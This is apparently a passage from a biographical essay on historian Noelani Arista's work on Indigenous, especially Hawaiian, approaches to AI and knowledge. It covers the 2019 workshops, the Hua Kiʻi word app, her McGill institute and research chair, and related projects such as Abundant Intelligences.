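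Lewis and Kite later gave more practical examples. In Garcia's *There Is No “Artificial” Intelligence*, Lewis describes caretakers of Hawaiian fishponds who want software to count fish. Murky water and refracted light make this difficult, and an experienced fishmaster also knows things about the fish that are hard to digitise. Lewis asks whether a model could learn from the fishmasters while the data stayed with the community. A programmer could work on this without regarding the model as kin.

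By 2022 Lewis seemed less troubled about scale. He told The Good Robot that good technology responds to local conditions, and that technology built for hundreds of millions of people had overwritten much that mattered to local communities. His answer is reasonable for a technology as local as a fishpond, but it supports Arista's argument less well, because the developers whose mana worries her mostly build for everyone at once.

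### Later responses

Scholars in New Zealand discussed similar questions with a group of Māori and other Pacific people at three meetings in Auckland in 2020. Lythberg, Wolfgramm and colleagues described the meetings in *Making relations* (2025), which acknowledges Lewis and his co-authors as pioneers and presents its own work as complementary to theirs. Some participants found the idea of AI as a relation quite natural. Caroline Matamua, who is Tongan, said that a kava bowl already holds knowledge and that "for us, there's no such thing as artificial intelligence" because everything is real.

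Matamua nevertheless doubted that AI could reciprocate a relationship. In a hongi, the Māori greeting, two people press noses and share breath. She said that if an AI approached her for a hongi, she would be performing one but the AI would not, partly because smell is part of the exchange. Natalie Robertson, a Māori academic, worried about where recordings of treasured knowledge go once someone uploads them, and what AI extracts from them.

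Albert Refiti, a Samoan scholar and co-author, gave the example of Samoans who took the first Europeans for relatives and named them accordingly. This evidently did not make the Europeans behave like relatives, which should worry anyone who hopes kinship will tame a powerful newcomer. Refiti wanted Pacific people to appropriate AI instead of being assimilated by it, as in earlier colonial encounters.

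In an Australian project, Bronwyn Carlson and Tamika Worrell of Macquarie University showed Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander participants a picture of an "AI Elder" and asked whether it could be useful, for example in reconnecting people with their culture. Carlson and Worrell (2026) report in *No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility* that the participants wanted to know who it would speak for and answer to. The researchers conclude that AI cannot be in relationship the way an elder is, because it cannot carry obligation or be held accountable.

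Carlson and Worrell's *Relational Futures*, the project's full report, presents initial findings from a survey of 36 people and yarning circles (group discussions) with 22. A summary of it, *Been briefed* (elliottbledsoe.wtf 2026), lists "false relationality" among the participants' concerns, meaning that AI could bypass "reciprocal and culturally grounded relationships". The participants saw some promise in AI for reviving languages. But the report's recommendations, as quoted in a catalogue entry for Macquarie University's *Relational Futures* (2026), include "clear limits on the use of AI in care and relational contexts".

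This is a small study, and the AI Elder was not Arista's idea. Her analogy also holds up fairly well against the point about accountability, because kalo (taro) cannot make promises or answer to a community either, and Hawaiians still have a relationship with it. The charge of false relationality is harder to answer, because a chatbot, unlike kalo, can sound like a relative while serving the interests of whoever runs it. If Arista's proposal encouraged people to overlook that, it would undermine her own complaint about developers.

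Sapignoli and Hudson (2026), in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, warn against presenting Indigenous peoples only as an alternative to everyone else's technology, since this hides a long record of borrowing and adaptation. The 2018 essay is open to this criticism where it describes Indigenous ways of knowing as "much better at respectfully accommodating the non-human". Arista's historical work is a good corrective, because it describes Hawaiians who adopted print, a foreign technology, and made it their own.

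### The 2019 workshops and the question of kapu

Arista made that connection herself in March and May 2019, when she and Lewis were among the organisers and participants of two workshops on Indigenous protocol and AI in Honolulu. Protocol here means both the proper way to begin and maintain a relationship and the rules by which computers communicate. Sapignoli and Hudson call the gathering, which drew people from fourteen communities, a key moment in the Indigenous AI movement.

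After the first workshop, Arista wrote that her interest in AI continued "the central concern of my work", how ancestral knowledge passes from one medium to the next. She had studied how Hawaiians carried that knowledge from speech into writing and print, and now she wanted to help carry it into digital form in ways that matched Hawaiian traditions of passing it on. She described trained Hawaiian memories as carved to hold large amounts of data, but added in a note that chants, prayers and histories are not data in the usual impersonal sense, because they depend on relationships between people.

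Her post has two aims that are in tension. She wants to return the huge store of Hawaiian knowledge to the everyday lives of the lāhui, the people or nation. She also wants to guard knowledge with kapu, as her ancestors did, against "shallow projections and proliferations". She wants this protection because digital media spread wrong or inexact knowledge so quickly that they may do lasting damage to the foundations of ʻike.

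This argument is more about accuracy than secrecy, and it allows a compromise in which someone publishes widely, supplies the context and corrects errors in public. Arista did roughly this with 365 Days of Aloha.

The history of print, however, supports access more than restriction. Much Hawaiian knowledge survives only because experts trained under kapu wrote it down, where anyone who could read might find it. The best historical argument for caution is that ethnographers later searched these open texts for valuable material.

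A kapu on digital knowledge would also be hard to enforce. In Arista's account of the 1820s, a kapu worked because chiefs could pronounce it and punish people who broke it. The post names no one who could do this for digital knowledge. Many of the newspapers are already online, so a new kapu could restrict how people use them but could hardly withdraw them. Arista also did not control the platform on which she ran her own project. At one of the Auckland meetings that Lythberg and colleagues describe, Refiti called Facebook "an AI platform with willing workers like me", who hand over their labour and intellectual property for nothing.

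### The 2020 position paper

The workshops led to the position paper that Lewis edited, published in January 2020. Arista wrote one chapter alone, "Indigenizing AI: The Overlooked Importance of Hawaiian Orality in Print", and another, "Indigenous Protocols in Action", with Caroline Running Wolf. Running Wolf, who is Crow, had managed a small team that built an app during the second workshop. Arista and ʻIkaʻaka Nāhuewai were the team's Hawaiian language experts, and they worked with two software engineers and a data scientist. Everyone on the team was Indigenous. Arista and Nāhuewai were used to projects that brought in Hawaiians late, as "consultants" who would vouch for a product's authenticity. This time they helped choose the idea and worked on it throughout.

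The app Hua Kiʻi gives users the Hawaiian word for an object they photograph. In its name, *hua* is short for a phrase meaning "word" and *kiʻi* means "image". But *hua* can also mean "fruit" and *kiʻi* "to pluck", so the name also suggests that the language is like ripe fruit, which will go to waste if nobody picks it.

The prototype used an existing image-recognition model to label a photograph in English, then used a list to match that label to a Hawaiian word. The team had a week, which was too short to train its own model. They chose a simple existing model with a vocabulary of 90 words, because a model with a thousand could label a dog by breed but not simply as "dog". The engineers admitted that they had built "an English AI app with a veneer of Hawaiian". They discovered that a Māori app, Kupu, already worked in much the same way.

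Arista and Nāhuewai compiled the Hawaiian list, which was difficult because preferred terms varied by region. When they asked on social media for the word for "backpack", speakers from the eastern islands of Maui and Hawaiʻi preferred different terms from speakers from the western islands of Oʻahu and Kauaʻi. A single translation would have hidden this difference. The work applied Arista's archival method on a very small scale, with living speakers as the source.

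The plan for later versions fits her method less well. Users would vote for the Hawaiian words they thought correct, and the votes would change the confidence level the app assigned to each answer. Voting is a sensible way to record what people say now, but it gives beginners the same weight as the trained experts whose testimony Arista values.

Her chapter in Lewis's position paper considers who should have authority over knowledge, which the 2019 post did not. She fears that power will pass to developers "trained to code, but not trained to know", who may bypass the community's rules about who can keep and transmit knowledge. She is just as wary of treating ancestry as a substitute for training, and hopes that the habit of basing authority on identity and performance will prove "another passing fad".

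She takes a similar view of Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples should control how data and knowledge from them are collected and used. Sapignoli and Hudson explain that the idea adapts a term from cloud computing, where data falls under the law of the country that stores it. Advocates argue that data from an Indigenous nation should fall under that nation's laws instead. Arista writes that for her the issue is "not about legality". Hawaiians first need recognition for their knowledge, and the money and institutions to study how their ancestors organised it, because legal control would be little use to people who could not read the material.

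Arista also qualifies the suggestion she and her co-authors made in *Making Kin with the Machines* that ethical AI might begin with the relationship between humans and machines. She says it would be remiss to argue this while neglecting relationships within Native communities, where many people live with the loss of their language and struggle to describe that loss in a foreign one. She asks whether computer memory will replace experts and elders, and with them the relationships through which people used to learn. The Australians who rejected the AI Elder had a very similar worry.

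The chapter's most original claim is that Hawaiians already have "a living source of artificial intelligence" in their written, sound and film archives, a theme she returned to in "Maoli Intelligence". Taken literally, this stretches the term, since somebody must search and interpret an archive to get an answer from it. But she has a practical reason for turning to the archives. She cites an estimate that fewer than 300 native speakers remain, and says the Hawaiian used in immersion schools differs markedly from that of the speakers who taught her twenty years earlier. The older language "thrives on the page", so an app that learned only from current speech would miss much of it.

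To organise those pages by computer, Arista wanted people with both customary training in Hawaiian knowledge and a degree in computing or design. Few such people existed, and she knew of no school that taught the two together.

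## McGill University and later work on AI, 2020 to 2026

McGill hired Arista in 2020 as an associate professor of history and director of Indigenous Studies. According to McGill University's *McGill welcomes new Indigenous profs* (2020), the university welcomed her at an online ceremony on 27 October, but she was still in Hawaiʻi and would not start work until pandemic travel restrictions ended. The job brought her to Montreal, where Lewis teaches. Initiative for Indigenous Futures' *Dr. Noelani Arista* lists her, then "incoming Chair" of the McGill programme, as a panellist on Indigenous protocol and AI.

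Her appointment was part of a hiring drive. In 2017 a task force under McGill's provost, its chief academic officer, had called on the university to appoint at least 35 tenured or tenure-track Indigenous professors by 2032. The provost then asked faculties to propose posts for Indigenous scholars, one of his advisers told the McGill Reporter for its article *McGill welcomes new Indigenous profs*. Six of the seven people at the October ceremony were new. Michael Loft, a Mohawk who had retired from the School of Social Work, recalled there that as a student in the early 1970s he knew of only one other Indigenous student at McGill.

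By October 2023 McGill had 50 Indigenous staff and faculty members, according to the McGill Reporter's *New Indigenous staff and faculty welcomed to McGill*. That figure includes people who are not professors, so it doesn't show how close the university was to its target.

### The language programme and the institute

James Crippen, a Tlingit linguist who documents the Tlingit language of Alaska and north-western Canada, was another newcomer in 2020. Arista and Crippen set up an MA-PhD programme in Indigenous language revitalization with Jessica Coon, a linguist who has worked on Mayan languages and Mi'gmaq.

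Arihwisaks Colin Benedict, one of its students, is Kanien'kehá:ka (Mohawk) from Akwesasne, where he teaches the Mohawk language to adult beginners. He told the McGill Reporter, in *Academic unit dedicated to Indigenous languages and knowledge takes shape at McGill*, that he chose the university because he could do advanced research and stay rooted in his community. He was looking forward to a planned language lab with recording equipment and transcription tools. His needs differ from those of a scholar of Hawaiian, who already has a million or more printed pages to read.

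The programme will eventually belong to the Faculty of Arts Institute for Indigenous Research and Knowledges (FAIIRK), which McGill approved in 2025. The 2017 task force had asked for a separate academic unit for Indigenous Studies. Arista was the institute's chief proponent, planned it around language, land and governance, and is its director.

She told the McGill Reporter that without such a unit "it's impossible to sustain a degree program". Indigenous Studies at McGill had long depended on sessional instructors, hired one term at a time, and on courses shared with other departments. A minor can run this way, but a full degree needs its required courses every year, and a programme without permanent teachers of its own cannot guarantee them. McGill's register of units, in its entry *Faculty of Arts Institute for Indigenous Research and Knowledges*, lists the institute as able to make appointments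 and eligible for tenure.

Arista's point about McGill is reasonable, though "impossible" is probably too strong as a general rule, since some universities run degrees through committees drawn from several departments. The institute's first full-time instructor was Wahéhshon Whitebean, a Kanien'kehá:ka oral historian from Kahnawà:ke who studies Indian Day Schools. McGill University's *Contact Us* page now lists Whitebean as an assistant professor of Indigenous Studies, whereas Arista's professorship is still in History and Classical Studies. The plan is to expand the minor into a bachelor's degree and later add a graduate programme.

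Whitebean described a kind of accountability that Arista had found missing among software developers. People in Kahnawà:ke stop Whitebean at the post office or the grocery store to discuss her research, and anyone who disagrees with it can knock on her door.

On 27 November 2021 McGill announced a gift of $13 million from Gerald Rimer, who graduated in 1956, and his three sons. McGill University's *Faculty of Arts Institute for Indigenous Research and Knowledges* says the gift was for renovating the Leacock Building as well as creating the institute, while the McGill Reporter mentions only $3 million for the institute. Arista explained the difference in an interview with the student newspaper, the *Tribune*, summarised in McGill University's *$13 million donation set to fund new Institute for Indigenous Research*. The family had been ready to give $10 million, and in the last hour of the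 meeting the sons met the team planning the institute and added $3 million for it. The other $10 million was therefore evidently for the building, and the headline about a $13 million institute is misleading.

By early 2026, builders were renovating rooms in Ferrier Hall for the institute, and the design included access for elders. Graduate students had organised the institute's first major public event, a symposium on Indigenous languages, for 23 and 24 April.

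### The research chair

Arista also holds a Canada Research Chair in Indigenous Land, Governance and Language, the institute's three subjects. The federal government funds these chairs to attract and keep leading researchers. McGill University's *Spotlight on Indigenous Research in the Faculty of Arts* dates hers to 2024. It may be slightly older, because McGill's *Noelani Arista and Cindy Blackstock Recipients of New Canadian Research Chairs* announced it together with a chair for Blackstock, a child welfare advocate, which *Spotlight* dates to 2023. Arista's is a Tier 2 chair, for "exceptional emerging researchers", and is worth $120,000 a year for five years, renewable once.

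The chair's research question is how Indigenous nations can uncover their own models of the relationship to land that underlies their laws and politics. The word "uncover" implies that these models already exist and that scholars have overlooked them, as Arista had argued about the Hawaiian-language archive.

Arista has been studying the years 1837 to 1845 with undergraduate assistants from history and law. During this period, the Hawaiian Kingdom produced a declaration of rights, its first constitution and a printed collection of laws that included customary law and kapu. The assistants learn to find, transcribe and organise sources in Hawaiian, English and French.

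Arista's argument is harder to support for this period than for the 1820s. In the dispute over Leoiki, she could show that chiefs pronounced a rule aloud and punished people who broke it. A constitution and a declaration of rights look much more like foreign imports. The presence of kapu in the printed laws supports her view that older Hawaiian law survived the change, but she would still have to show how much of the constitution itself came from that older law.

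### The Marketplace interview

In December 2022 Kimberly Adams interviewed Arista for the American business programme Marketplace, in *What we can learn from an Indigenous approach to AI*. Arista began with how people relate to knowledge as part of a long tradition in their own communities. She repeated her argument that Hawaiians used palapala to add to oral practice, not to replace it. She said computers now raise the question of how to keep traditions moving as technology changes. She wants to keep "the sovereignty of our knowledges intact through those transformations".

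Arista did not define this sovereignty. It seems to mean that Hawaiians go on deciding how to arrange, perform and teach what they know, whatever device stores it. If so, Hawaiians in her own history handled the arrival of print very well by that standard, yet within a few generations of the 1896 law on English in schools, most could not read what their ancestors had printed. Their skill with print did not protect the knowledge once other people controlled the schools. Arista had played down legal control of data in 2020, but the effects of the 1896 law suggest that legal control matters more than she allowed.

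Arista complained that the ready-made devices Hawaiian families can buy do not speak Hawaiian, even though these families are trying to bring the language back into the home. Children who talk to the devices therefore keep practising "colonial languages". Even an accurate, polite and private voice assistant could take up time in which a child might have spoken Hawaiian.

Adams asked for an example of AI built on kinship or relationships. Arista said some were probably under way or already finished, then talked about virtual and augmented reality. Her first three experiences with them had been in Anishinaabe and Māori, not English. She also described *Piko*, an immersive work by the Hawaiian filmmaker Chris Kahunahana, who spent whole days and nights filming in the shadow of Mauna Kea so that viewers could watch clouds, rain and stars pass over. She contrasted this with the beaches most people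 imagine. Every valley in Hawaiʻi has its own named winds and rains, and immersive video can give people who cannot read Hawaiian some sense of this.

These are good examples of what Arista wants from technology, and they recall the place names in the laments she once copied from microfilm, but none of them requires AI. In late 2022 she could describe the purpose of a relational AI more easily than she could give an example of one.

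### A machine to practise with

Adams then asked whether such technology might relieve people who constantly have to explain their culture to outsiders. Arista agreed that explaining was a burden and said she would rather build tools for the people who ask her to do it. One would be a talkative assistant, like Alexa, that learners could use to practise basic Hawaiian. She said it would remove "the guilt or the burden of shame", because learners could make mistakes in private and at their own pace, and would then have the courage to go out and speak with people.

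McGill University's *A Cree-speaking Alexa bot?* describes a similar interest in voice services that teach children and in speech-to-text software. The headline suggests a possible use, but the article does not report that anyone had built such a bot.

The proposal partly addresses Arista's earlier fear that computers might replace elders, since learners would use the machine only for the embarrassing early stage and then return to the community. But a learner who finds the machine comfortable may never leave it, and a company that earns money from its use would have little reason to encourage them to.

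Another difficulty is that beginners cannot tell when a fluent machine is wrong, so they could practise its mistakes for months before meeting anyone who would correct them. The developers would also have to choose which form of Hawaiian it used, since usage differs between islands and between immersion schools and older native speakers. A practice partner that used a single standard form might make learners less ashamed of their Hawaiian but less able to understand an elder.

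After taking part in a working group on Indigenous AI, she began recruiting Indigenous students to McGill's PhD programme in computer science rather than leave this work to existing technology companies. She wanted experts who could work face to face with communities, which she called the most difficult part, and who could gradually change the ideas behind computing. The recruiting responds to the shortage she had described in 2020 of people trained in both customary knowledge and computing. A computer science PhD covers only the computing, so students would still have to learn customary knowledge from their communities or from programmes like her own.

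Arista hopes that the division between science and humanities will eventually disappear. Her ancestors crossed the Pacific using the stars and their chants, she said, and did not put these in separate disciplines. Neither she nor Adams brought up AI regulation or catastrophic risk from AI.

### "Maoli Intelligence"

Arista told Marketplace that she had just finished editing an essay on these questions, "Maoli Intelligence: Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Futurity". It appeared the following year as a chapter in Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI* (2023), directly after one by Lewis. *Maoli* can mean "real" or "genuine" as well as "native", so the title is presumably a play on "artificial intelligence".

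The book collects ideas about intelligent machines from many cultures, as an alternative to Hollywood's. It came out of a research project that ran from 2018 to 2022. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists DeepMind Ethics & Society, now part of Google DeepMind, among the project's funders. A leading AI developer therefore helped pay for the project, and Arista, who contributed to the book, is a critic of AI developers' power.

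In the interview, Arista connected the essay with the habit of leaving Indigenous people in the past, as if only settlers had technology. She said its argument is that "the past is not past, it's presence", and that the past makes the future possible. She therefore cannot separate history from technology, and added that "history is futurity in Hawaiian". Hawaiian phrases in the title of her 2019 post on AI give this some support, since the one for the past literally means the time in front and the one for the future means the time behind.

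The claim is easiest to accept as a statement about sources. If a community's knowledge is in old newspapers, what it can teach its children or a machine depends on how well someone has read those newspapers. It does not follow that old knowledge will fit new problems, and Arista's method of tracing how words change over time guards against assuming that it will.

### Machine learning for the Hawaiian archive

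Arista plans to widen access to ʻike by using machine learning to organise Hawaiian sources in traditional ways. According to her McGill biography, this should also provide models for scholars who work with sources in other Indigenous languages.

Arista's archival method suggests what an AI system might do, though the biography does not describe a design. A search of the digitised newspapers for *hala* returns pages about pandanus trees mixed with pages about people who have died. Arista would want to know whether each text was a lament, a notice or a history, who composed it, who had taught it to the writer, and where its phrases had appeared before. Trained readers could label a few thousand texts this way, and a model could learn from them to suggest labels for pages that nobody has read. Software could also flag phrases such as *wahi a* ("according to") and link lines that later composers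 borrowed from earlier chants. Arista had to make such comparisons from her own reading, so a machine would probably save the most time there.

A model that has learned the usual features of a lament may treat an unusual one as ordinary and miss the departures from convention that Arista looks for. A system that followed her method would have to send doubtful cases to a trained reader. It would also need a way to respect kapu on some knowledge while increasing access to the rest, and she has not said who would decide what to restrict.

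Another biography, which lists her as director of Indigenous Studies at McGill University, describes the planned models as "scalable". Her archival methods may scale better than the kinship ideas of 2018, but few Indigenous languages have texts comparable to the Hawaiian newspapers for a model to learn from.

Crippen told the McGill Reporter that most Indigenous languages of North America have fairly large words, because part of the sentence structure has moved into the word. A simple word list, like the one behind the photograph app Hua Kiʻi, would work poorly for them. Other communities could more easily copy Arista's procedure of asking how their own experts arranged knowledge than any particular Hawaiian system.

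Her McGill biography names no system or dataset that carries out the aim. Hua Kiʻi, from 2019, remains the clearest example of an AI system that she helped to build, and she told the University of Hawaiʻi that she was proudest of the prototyping group's work. Her assistants' transcriptions could one day help to train a model, though McGill presents them only as historical research. Her latest interest lays the groundwork for a system that would carry out the aim. A biography written after McGill appointed her to the research chair describes that interest as how Hawaiians traditionally organised knowledge and how to pass it on ethically, with implications for other Indigenous peoples "in the global age of AI".

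### Abundant Intelligences

Abundant Intelligences is the largest project to grow out of the group Arista worked with in 2019. Lewis directs it with Hemi Whaanga, a Māori scholar at Massey University in New Zealand. Canada's New Frontiers in Research Fund gave it C$23 million, about US$17 million, according to the University of Hawaiʻi (2023). The funding runs from March 2023 to February 2029. In local groups called pods, including one at the University of Hawaiʻi, language keepers and other knowledge holders design and test prototypes with engineers and scientists.

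Abundant Intelligences examines how to adapt existing computational methods to Indigenous knowledge systems, which is close to what Arista wants to do with the Hawaiian archive. The programme also aims to use oral traditions to improve how machines interpret the context of stories. Its goals are broader than hers, since they include using Indigenous knowledge to guide the development of AI in general.

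Arista does not appear to have a formal role in Abundant Intelligences. Her three co-authors from 2018, Lewis, Kite and Pechawis, attended its first residency in May and June 2023, but the programme's *Montalvo Residency Report* does not list her as an organiser or participant. Her McGill biography does not mention the programme either.
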